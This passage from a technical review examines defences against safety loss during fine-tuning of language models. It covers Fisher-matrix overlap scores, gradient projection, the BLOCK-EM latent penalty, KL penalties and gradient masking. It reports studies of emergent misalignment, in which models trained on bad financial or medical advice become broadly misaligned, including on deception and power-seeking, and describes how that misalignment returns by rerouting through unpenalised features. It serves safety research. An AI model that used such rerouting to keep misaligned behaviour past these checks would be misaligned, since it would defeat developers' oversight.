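Protecting more directions would close this gap but restrict learning of the new task. The Fisher matrix for science questions was also concentrated, with its top five eigenvalues making up 52% of the sum, so low rank does not mean that the directions matter only for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues doubt defences based on subspaces for the same reason. If the new task needs the same directions, its first gradient will overlap with them, and the second part of the Alignment Instability Condition fails. The damage then grows as t², and a projection that prevents it also prevents some of the learning.

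### What the experiments tested

The researchers tested two parts of their theory in small language models. One was whether the safety Fisher matrix has low rank. The full matrix would be far too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. Using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, they found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply in every type of module.

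Part of that result was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the model. The informative part is how steeply the eigenvalues fall within those 100. Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions is stronger evidence, because both matrices came from samples of the same size and the safety matrix was more concentrated.

The other ingredient was the damage formula. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers took the change in each weight matrix, compressed it to a vector u in the same way, and calculated an *overlap score*

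OS = uᵀFu

This is twice the damage that the Fisher approximation predicts for that change. They compared it with how harmful the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests were. An automated judge rated the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives those ratings for seven training sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
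|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Maths word problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

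Under full fine-tuning, the bad-advice sets had overlap scores similar to the openly harmful set's, while the first three sets scored much lower. The chosen Alpaca examples made both models much more harmful, but their overlap scores were not clearly different from those of the benign sets. The maths problems also complicate the comparison, because they count as benign but raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

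Under LoRA, the relationship between overlap and harmfulness was unclear. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. If so, this is a serious limitation, because many fine-tuning runs use LoRA.

The overlap score is computed from the weight change at the end of training, so it can flag a model before anyone tests it on harmful requests, but it cannot screen a dataset before training. None of the experiments measured damage at successive points in training, which is necessary to test the t⁴ law, and none trained a model with a projection defence.

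The researchers also did not measure the curvature coupling γ. They describe the second-order analysis as needing too much computation, but the acceleration Hg does not require the whole matrix H. Subtracting the gradient after a small step from the gradient before it, then dividing by the learning rate, gives a good estimate of Hg. In the two-weight example, this is ((−1, 0) − (−1, −0.05)) / 0.1 = (0, 0.5). Before a long run, a developer could use this estimate to check whether training is about to curve into a known set of sensitive directions.

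### A guarantee for image generators

Some projection methods have their own formal guarantees. *Beyond Memorization* (Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, 2025) describes a method meant to let an image generator learn from copyrighted pictures without learning the protected details. From pictures of the film character Kung Fu Panda, for example, the model should learn what a panda doing kung fu looks like, but not the character's shorts, waistband and ears.

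For each picture they write two captions, one for the general scene and one for the forbidden details. They calculate a training gradient for each, g_main and g_feat, and subtract part of the second from the first:

g⊥ = g_main − λ (g_main · g_feat / ‖g_feat‖²) g_feat

Here λ is the strength of the projection. The method then rescales g⊥ to the length of g_main and takes the step. With λ = 1, g⊥ is orthogonal to g_feat, so to first order the step does not improve the model's ability to produce the picture from the forbidden caption.

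That guarantee applies to an infinitely small step. A real step with learning rate η also changes the forbidden loss by a term that is proportional to η² and depends on the loss's curvature, and this term can lower the loss. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz also prove that the weights' component along g_feat stays constant, but this holds over many steps only if g_feat keeps the same direction. Their method recalculates g_feat for each picture and caption, which helps the projection follow a changing direction but allows later steps to move the weights along earlier forbidden directions.

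The argument about adversarial prompts has a similar gap. It holds only if every prompt designed to extract the forbidden details has a gradient in the same subspace, which here is a single line. A different description of the same character would usually give a different gradient.

The experiments did not meet the theorem's main condition either. Training was unstable at λ = 1, so Kothandaraman and Pytlarz used λ = 0.1, which leaves 90% of the forbidden component in place before the rescaling. If the two gradients start with a cosine of 0.8, the cosine after projection is still 0.77. The rescaling may contribute to the instability. Two captions of the same picture can have very similar gradients, and at a cosine of 0.99 and λ = 1, the projection leaves only 14% of the gradient's length, which the rescaling then multiplies by about seven.

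The method nevertheless reduced copying considerably. In the largest test, with 2,413 pictures, a score for similarity to the training images fell from 0.62 to 0.22. With a single training picture, it fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. When Kothandaraman and Pytlarz searched for prompts that would recover the originals, the score in a test with 395 pictures was 0.25 with projection and 0.46 without it. The theorem does not explain these results, which are evidence for the weak projection they actually used. That projection nearly doubled the training time.

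## Penalising movement of selected features, and what happens when training continues

Projection blocks movement along chosen directions, while a feature penalty discourages it by raising the training loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested such a penalty in detail with BLOCK-EM (EM stands for emergent misalignment). It prevented most of the misalignment during one pass over the training data. With further training, the misalignment came back even though the penalty stayed near zero.

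### A penalty with a direction

BLOCK-EM penalises the 20 latents that passed the induce-and-repair search at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The penalty is one-sided, applying only when a latent moves in the same direction as it did during training on bad financial advice. For example, if a latent that rose during that training has an original activity of 0.5 at some token, a rise to 0.8 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the penalty at that token, while a fall to 0.2 adds nothing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu multiplied the average penalty by a strength λ of up to 100,000.

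Some latents need to be kept from becoming less active, because they seem to suppress misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that are less active in misaligned models than in the original model. Raising several of them re-aligned the misaligned models, but lowering them in the original model often caused little misalignment. The researchers see these latents as protective, unlike the persona latents, which drive misalignment. If they are right, a penalty that only held harmful latents down would let the protective ones become less active.

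BLOCK-EM's search may miss many protective latents. For the main set of 20, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept only latents that could induce at least some misalignment, which protective latents tend not to do. The penalty also cannot protect a latent that is already inactive on financial text, just as it could not protect a "harmful request" feature during training on cooking questions.

### One pass over the data

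The test was demanding because a successful block had to let the model learn to give the bad financial advice in its training data while keeping it well behaved on everything else. Each run trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 5,900 examples, or about 92 steps at 64 examples per step.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured broad behaviour on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. These covered subjects such as deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations. Two other language models graded the severity of misalignment in each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Garbled, off-topic and absurd answers counted as incoherent instead, so that a block would not appear to work just because it had damaged the model.

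Without the penalty, misalignment rose from 0% to 40%. A penalty strength of 1,000 cut this to 21% with almost no incoherence. A strength of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. The model continued to give bad financial advice at a high rate at all strengths tested, and its training loss rose only modestly. These figures are averages over three runs. Each prompt accounts for 3.4 percentage points, so 2.8% is not reliably different from zero, but the fall from 40% is far too large to be noise.

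The same 20 latents also reduced misalignment outside finance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised them while training on six domains, including health advice. At a penalty strength of 13,000, broad misalignment fell by an average of 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models' adherence to their training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Latents from a search based on health advice also reduced misalignment in the finance runs. The full procedure, with a separate autoencoder and a new search for each model, also greatly reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

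A set of 42 latents may do even better, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu report inconsistent figures for it. They give the average reduction in misalignment as 95% in one place and almost 98% in another, and the gain in task adherence as both 25% and 40%.

### Whether these latents were responsible

Any penalty restricts training, which might reduce misalignment regardless of what the penalty targets. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated the runs with 20 randomly chosen latents, and misalignment did not fall. This control is weaker than it looks because most latents are inactive on most text, so penalising 20 random ones would barely restrict training.

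A better comparison penalised the 20 latents whose activity had changed most in the misaligned model, chosen without using the steering tests. This gave only a partial reduction, so the steering tests provided information about which latents to penalise that the size of the change did not.

The most informative control used the same 20 latents but shuffled their signs, so the penalty discouraged decreases in some latents that had risen and increases in some that had fallen. Protection was much weaker, which suggests that the direction of the penalty matters as well as which latents it targets. Penalising only the latents that had risen, or only those that had fallen, also worked less well than penalising both.

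No single latent explained the result. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect. In a further comparison of 15 sets with 20 to 100 latents, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more but also reduced task adherence. A strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training.

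Protection was much weaker when Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the search and the penalty at layer 32, the last layer. This may be partly because the layer 32 autoencoder came from the base version of Llama, not the chat version.

A penalty at layer 20 sends its gradient only to layers 1–20. The later layers are trained only on the task loss, so they can compensate for the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this by freezing layers 21–32. Freezing alone made little difference, leaving misalignment at 38%. Adding the penalty reduced it to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its original level even at a penalty strength of 50,000. The model still learned the bad financial advice as well as before. For a single pass, penalising the latents and freezing the layers above them worked better than the penalty alone.

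### When training continues

Ustaomeroglu and Qu next trained for several passes at a constant learning rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, the average rate in the single-pass runs. Misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. The model they examined most closely had trained for two passes at a strength of 3,000, and about 32% of its answers were misaligned.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, which at this strength allows very little movement. If one latent rose by 0.1 on one token in a hundred, the average penalty would be only 0.0001, but multiplying by 3,000 would add 0.3 to the loss. The protected latents can therefore hardly have moved in the harmful direction on the training text, yet the behaviour they had controlled still changed.

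Some of the 32% may already have been present after one pass. At that point, a strength of 1,000 had left 21% of answers misaligned, so a strength of 3,000 probably left some as well. The two experiments used different learning-rate schedules, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. The detailed analysis below covers this moderately blocked model, and the explanation might differ for one trained at a strength of 100,000.

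Work on unblocked models suggests why the pressure towards general misbehaviour persists. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution and takes a smaller change to the weights. A penalty on 20 latents discourages one route to the general solution but doesn't remove these advantages, and longer training gives the optimiser more time to find another route. Schreiber and Goldstein's advice to stop early may therefore also apply to blocked runs.

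Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the behaviour's return. The latents might have changed meaning, so that holding them in place no longer protected anything. Later layers might have rebuilt the behaviour. They favour the third explanation, that other features at layer 20 took over.

### Whether the latents kept their meaning

The penalty measures features through an autoencoder trained on the original model. If fine-tuning moved the persona to a new direction, the old latents could stay unchanged while the persona strengthened. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is unlikely to be the main cause. Earlier research found that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version, and the pair's own autoencoder continued to reconstruct layer 20 activations well during the longer training.

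Good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual latents kept their meaning. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a linear autoencoder. Let the columns of W be perpendicular unit vectors, so that the autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector h as WWᵀh. Now rotate the columns among themselves with an orthogonal matrix Q, so that W′ = WQ. Then

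W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction is identical, but each latent now measures a mixture of what the old latents measured.

The same thing can happen when the autoencoder stays fixed and the model changes. Suppose the original model represents a reckless persona as (1, 0), where the two numbers are the activities of latents 1 and 2. After fine-tuning, the model represents the same persona as (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder reconstructs both vectors perfectly. Latent 1 has fallen and latent 2 has risen, so a penalty on rises in latent 1 would be zero.

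Sparse autoencoders allow less rotation than linear ones, because a large rotation would usually require many more active latents and spoil the reconstruction. Gupte and colleagues trained the small language model Pythia-160M on its own output for five rounds, and the original autoencoder reconstructed its activations progressively worse. Further training of the autoencoder largely repaired the reconstruction, but simple classifiers that used only the one, two or five most useful latents remained less accurate, even though classifiers using all the latents recovered. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the results varied between layers.

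These models had changed a lot. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, was 2.13 times that of a control model trained on human text. Two passes of LoRA training probably alter Llama much less, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's autoencoder never needed retraining. Their argument that the features kept their meaning is therefore reasonable, but reconstruction alone doesn't prove it.

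Ordinary fine-tuning can also change latents by different amounts while the autoencoder's reconstruction stays acceptable. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compares a standard L2 penalty with one that discourages the model from adding or removing autoencoder latents. The original autoencoder fitted both fine-tuned models, leaving at most 25% of the variance unexplained, but the model with the latent penalty used more of the original latents.

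Measures of a whole layer can also miss changes in its latents. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared each resulting model's activations with the original model's. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.96 at the three layers studied. The similarity between the corresponding lists of latents fell as low as 0.557, in layer 22 of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the model trained on refusals, the similarities at that layer were 0.980 for the activations and 0.707 for the latents.

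Chopra measured changes in activity, which do not by themselves show changes in meaning. A latent might become more active simply because its subject now comes up more often in the model's own reasoning. A more direct test would have been to steer the original 20 latents in the model whose misalignment had returned, to see whether they still controlled its behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead reused the scores from the first search, which came from models trained without the penalty.

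### Whether later layers rebuilt the behaviour

Misalignment still returned during longer training when layers 21–32 were frozen, so changes to these later layers were not necessary for its return. Such changes might still contribute when the layers are free to train.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested that possibility with activation patching. They used the model with 32% misalignment, whose later layers had trained freely. Each time it generated a token, they replaced its layer 20 activations with those of the original model on the same text. The misaligned model's own layers 21–32 then completed the computation. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

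So the later layers could not produce the misbehaviour when they received ordinary activations from layer 20. The signal must already be present at that layer. If each of the 29 prompts contributed one answer, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, well below 32%.

The result doesn't rule out that the two parts of the model produce the misalignment together. The later layers might have learned to amplify a faint signal from layer 20, in which case removing the signal would also remove the misalignment. The frozen run shows only that the model can become misaligned without such a signal.

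A second patching experiment was less conclusive. Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model generate its answer normally. Patches in earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patches in later ones. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the cause lies early in the model.

The architecture explains part of the pattern. Generated tokens get information about the prompt through attention, and each attention module reads the activations at its own layer. A patch after layer 5 can affect what 27 later layers read from the prompt, while a patch after layer 30 can affect only two. Later patches would therefore tend to have less effect even if the misalignment did not begin early.

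### Whether other features at layer 20 took over

The successful patch replaced all 4,096 numbers in the layer-20 vector. These numbers encode the 20 penalised latents, roughly 131,000 other latents and any information the autoencoder doesn't capture. The patch therefore shows that the signal is in layer 20, but not which features carry it.

A finer patch could separate these possibilities. Restoring only the 20 latents to their original activity would show whether they had started to contribute again, and restoring everything else would show whether other features were responsible. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would need its own test, because adding more latents to the list would not cover it.

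Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned, looking for replacement latents. They found a new set of 20 at layer 20 that could steer the model's behaviour. The new latents averaged 14% on the induce-and-repair score, compared with 24% for the original set, so they had about 0.6 times the original set's steering capacity.

This ratio is hard to interpret. Steering cannot remove more misalignment than a model has, and the new search started from a less misaligned model, so its maximum possible score was lower. A more serious problem is that the first search also found weaker latents, but only the best 20 were kept. The next 20 might have scored 14% too. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell whether the new latents could always steer the model or gained that ability through longer training.

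Blocking the new latents is a better test of whether training relies on them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined candidates from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the long runs. Misalignment stayed consistently lower than with the original 20 but did not disappear. This fits the idea that other features at layer 20 had carried part of the behaviour. However, any larger set would be expected to have this effect, since adding latents had usually reduced misalignment in the earlier comparisons. A set of 100 latents from the first search alone would have been the right control.

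Feature overlap is a plausible mechanism by which other features could take over. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful features that point in similar directions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 131,000 feature directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding one unit along the first adds 0.3 along the second.

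Fine-tuning on bad financial advice presumably strengthens some features that the task needs. If Minegishi and colleagues are right, strengthening them also strengthens neighbouring harmful features. A penalty on 20 latents would restrain only the harmful features among those 20. Ordinary learning of the task would keep strengthening the others, even if the optimiser found no way around the penalty.

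### Whether the latents stayed still on other prompts

All three explanations assume that the original latents remained inactive when the model misbehaved. The near-zero penalty does not establish this, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu calculated it on answers in the financial training set but measured misalignment with questions about other subjects. A latent might stay at its original level on the financial answers and still rise on a question about seizing power.

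That would be leakage, which needs a different remedy. If the original latents were still responsible, adding more latents to the list would help little, but calculating the penalty on more varied text might stop the original ones from rising.

Most of the tests cannot distinguish a rise in the original latents on the evaluation prompts from a takeover by other features. Freezing the later layers would not have stopped such a rise, and patching the whole of layer 20 would have removed its effect. The autoencoder could have reconstructed the activations well in either case.

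The repeated search provides some evidence against leakage. It starts from the latents that moved most on prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. If the original 20 had risen sharply on those prompts, they should have been strong candidates again, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the latents they found as new. The search also calculates how far each of the original 20 moved on these prompts, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not report those figures, which would have tested the assumption directly.

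The evidence for compensation at layer 20 is therefore good but incomplete. The frozen and patched runs make it unlikely that the later layers were the main cause, but the evidence about which features carried the signal is much weaker.

### Penalising every feature

One response to rerouting is to stop choosing features and penalise all of them. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, did this with image models such as CLIP. Their method, LDIFS, combines the activations from several depths into one long vector, Φ, and penalises the squared distance from its original value:

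L_total = L_task + λ · average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

Here Φ₀ comes from the model before fine-tuning, so nobody has to identify a harmful latent in advance, and no feature is left out of the penalty because a search missed it. Preserving only the last layer's features did not prevent much forgetting, so it was important to include features from several layers.

Mukhoti and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on data not used for the penalty, which the BLOCK-EM experiments did not do. They calculated the penalty only on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, but the features also stayed close to their original values on two sets of pictures of everyday objects and animals and on a set of traffic signs. Holding features still on the training data can therefore protect them on other data, at least when the penalty covers nearly all the features. The same may not be true of a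 penalty on 20 latents, which leaves the rest of the layer free to change.

To measure forgetting, they trained a new linear classifier on the model's features for each of several other datasets and compared its accuracy before and after fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, this accuracy fell by an average of 3.75 percentage points. With the penalty, it rose by 1.32 points, and accuracy on EuroSAT itself dropped only from 98.87% to 98.22%. For fine-tuning on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the penalty reduced the average drop from 8.73 points to 0.29. Because the classifiers were newly trained, this test shows that the information is still available in the features, but not that the model's original readout still works.

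The method was far less effective against misalignment in a language model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied it to the residual stream at every fifth layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on four sets of harmful answers. The table shows how often it then gave misaligned answers to general questions and, after the slash, to questions from the domain it was trained on. The last column gives their results for a penalty on the model's outputs.

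| Training data | No penalty | Penalty on all features | Penalty on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 3.6% / 53.0% | 0.4% / 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 26.8% / 22.0% | 2.2% / 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 51.7% | 20.2% / 51.3% | 1.6% / 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 16.8% | 24.4% / 17.7% | 2.0% / 6.6% |

The penalty on all features made almost no difference to either kind of misbehaviour, probably because it was too weak to constrain the model. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 1.0, and the results barely changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed strengths in the thousands, although the two scales are not directly comparable. A much stronger penalty on all features might reduce misalignment, but it might also prevent the model from learning the task.

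### Penalising the output

An output penalty compares the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when both models' probabilities for the next token are identical, and it grows as their predictions diverge. Any internal change that alters the predictions on the training text increases the loss, including changes that a feature penalty would miss.

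It also opposes the task directly. In the four-weight network used earlier, a penalty on the feature f allowed the output y to reach its target of 3 while f stayed at 2. A penalty of λ(y − 2)² on the output would leave y at 2 + 1/(1 + 2λ), which at λ = 1 is 2.33, a third of the way to the target.

Kaczér and colleagues found both effects. At a strength of 0.1, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 90% to 92% on every dataset, but the model also learned much less of the behaviour in its training data. Misbehaviour in the trained domain fell from 51.7% to 35.8% for medical advice and from 22.7% to 8.7% for legal advice. At a strength of 0.01, the model learned the bad medical advice in full, but broad misalignment fell only from 19.8% to 15.4%.

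They also trained the model on harmless tasks, since losing the ability to give bad advice may not seem like much of a loss. One was an algebra exercise in which the usual symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with altered symbols, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The original model gives the correct answers very low probability, so learning them requires the kind of change that the penalty opposes.

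The problem did not appear in a more realistic test. On questions in Faroese, a language the model could barely handle beforehand, accuracy was 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. The harm from the penalty seems to depend on how strongly the new task contradicts the model's existing predictions.

The protection can also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after very little further training without the penalty. A model that has learned only the narrow behaviour may therefore remain close to the general one, and anyone who trains it further would have to keep the penalty.

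Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method, BLOCK-EM, with a KL penalty across six domains and found that BLOCK-EM retained more task performance for a given reduction in misalignment. It also did better than three steering and prompting methods, including preventative steering, which adds an undesirable direction to the activations during training.

They did not compare it with the method that worked best overall for Kaczér and colleagues, which mixes a small number of harmless examples into the training data and blocks nothing. The method selects examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than aligned models do. With 5% extra data, broad misalignment fell by an average of 94.3%. For medical advice it fell from 19.8% to 1.5%, and the model learned the task as fully as it did without protection. Choosing the examples requires a few misaligned models for comparison, but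 no autoencoder or list of features.

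## Confining new knowledge to chosen parameters with gradient masks

The blocks described so far are meant to keep existing features in place. Gradient masks can also control where a model stores new knowledge. The developer chooses which parameters each training example can change. If texts about virology can change only one small part of the network, knowledge of virology should collect there, and the developer can delete that part after training.

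### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. It leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the data. If a is a layer's output and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·sg(a)

where sg is a stop-gradient. The sum always equals a, so the model's predictions don't change. Where m is 0, no training signal passes back through that part of the output.

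To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues used three steps called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added extra neurons to some layers of a 28-million-parameter model, then trained it from scratch on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in these layers, so the new neurons did more of the learning. Finally, they deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

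They also hid some of the labels, so training treated some forest stories as ordinary ones. Routing then removed more knowledge of forests than retraining from scratch without the labelled stories (data filtering). Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed.

Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by *absorption*. Suppose a prediction is r + f, where r comes from the parameters the developer will keep and f from the removable ones, and the right answer is 1. Both parts start at 0. If labelled examples first raise f to 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1. An unlabelled example then updates both parts equally, so r ends at 0.05. Without the labelled examples, r would have reached 0.5.

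Absorption also seems to extend to related concepts. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the gradients for the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The output vectors for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also ended up among those most closely aligned with that dimension.

Removal was much less precise in their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology texts but only 0.03 above on web text, so a small targeted effect remained.

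### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, they reserve 64 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads in every transformer block. The weights into and out of these components form the removable set, θ_forget. All other parameters, normally including the token embeddings, form θ_retain.

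They then divide the training data into three groups. Examples with an uncertain label go into the unlabelled group, along with most of the wanted data.

| Examples | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normal | Set the gradients of θ_retain to zero | θ_forget |
| Labelled as wanted | Set θ_forget to zero | Normal | θ_retain |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

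After training, they set θ_forget to zero permanently. The rule for wanted examples prepares the model for this because it trains the retained parameters to make good predictions alone.

Selective Gradient Masking masks parameter gradients, whereas gradient routing masks activation gradients. This difference matters most for W₂, the output matrix of an MLP module. The gradient of W₂ is δaᵀ, where a is its input activation vector and δ is the loss gradient at its output. Masking the gradient of a leaves δaᵀ unchanged, so unwanted examples can still alter W₂. It also blocks part of the gradient to earlier layers, including their removable units. Selective Gradient Masking completes the backward pass before discarding the parameter gradients that should have no effect.

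### Removing Spanish and measuring spillover

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English children's stories and their Spanish translations, 1.2 billion tokens in all, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They labelled 25% of the English stories as wanted and left the rest unlabelled. To imitate a classifier that misses some unwanted text, they also left some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

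When 1% of the Spanish was missed, the masked model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. A model trained with a filter that missed the same 1% learned noticeably more Spanish. But masking slowed the learning of English. The masked model's final English loss was roughly the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

Some knowledge from the missed examples still reaches the retained parameters. Shilov and colleagues call this leakage, but *spillover* avoids confusion with changes that slip past a block on an existing feature. To measure it, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating Spanish tokens to Spanish loss. They then found the point on the curve that matched the masked model after removal:

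spillover = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but performed like an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a spillover of about 0.007. Filtering always has a spillover of 1, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

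In the 64-million-parameter model, spillover stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. At 40%, 287 million tokens were unlabelled, so a spillover of 0.02 would be equivalent to 5.7 million tokens. Across four models from 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models consistently had less spillover, although the number of removable units per block stayed the same.

The true spillover figures may be somewhat higher. Deleting parameters can make Spanish words so improbable that the loss exaggerates how much the model has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons by training a small adjustment to the output scores, but not when measuring spillover.

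They also looked for absorption directly. Relative to the size of the weights, unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the removable parameters than unlabelled English text did. In the retained parameters, the gradients were similar in size but slightly larger for English. Gradient size therefore explains only part of the low spillover, and gradient direction may matter too.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

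The second experiment used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, with Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared masking against two filters, a weak one that dropped only these articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

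The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure means the model knows much less about the subject.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same total compute. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and harmed knowledge of neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge.

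Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the masked model's knowledge of biology by fine-tuning all its parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They did the same to a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted text. The RMU model returned to the ordinary model's biology loss in 50 steps, while the masked model took 350. Those 350 steps contained 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as the original training set, so the masked model had to learn much of the subject again.

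But the strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. Masking was therefore about as durable as never training on the labelled articles, and the sevenfold difference mostly reflects how easily fine-tuning reverses RMU. The masked model's slightly worse general ability did not explain its resistance to relearning. When training of a weakly filtered model was stopped early to match the masked model's general loss, the two relearned about equally slowly, although the masked model's biology loss fell faster at first.

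Even before the deletion, the masked model was 85% behind in biology by the same compute measure, so its knowledge of the subject had not simply collected in the removable part. One head and 64 units per block apparently could not learn biology well by themselves. With 256 units and unmasked embeddings and MLP output matrices, the shortfall was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. A developer who wants both a knowledgeable version and a safe one would therefore have to accept less complete removal.

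### When strict masking goes wrong

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) got much worse results from strict masking in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted a model to forget particular passages it had memorised, rather than a whole subject. Their training set contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, and 20,000 stories that appeared once. The repeated stories could update only designated "memorisation" neurons in the MLP modules, and the other stories could update only the general neurons.

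Even before any neurons were deleted, the masked model predicted new stories considerably worse than an ordinary model did. Its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which were good examples of English. Deleting the memorisation neurons made predictions even worse, and more so the longer the model had trained.

The second problem is that the two groups of neurons adapt to each other, so controlling where a model stores something does not guarantee that the rest will work without it. Suppose the output should equal 3 and is the sum of g from the general neurons and m from the memorisation neurons. If m = 1 while the general neurons train, they learn g = 2. Deleting the memorisation neurons then leaves the output at 2, even though the mask blocked every forbidden update.

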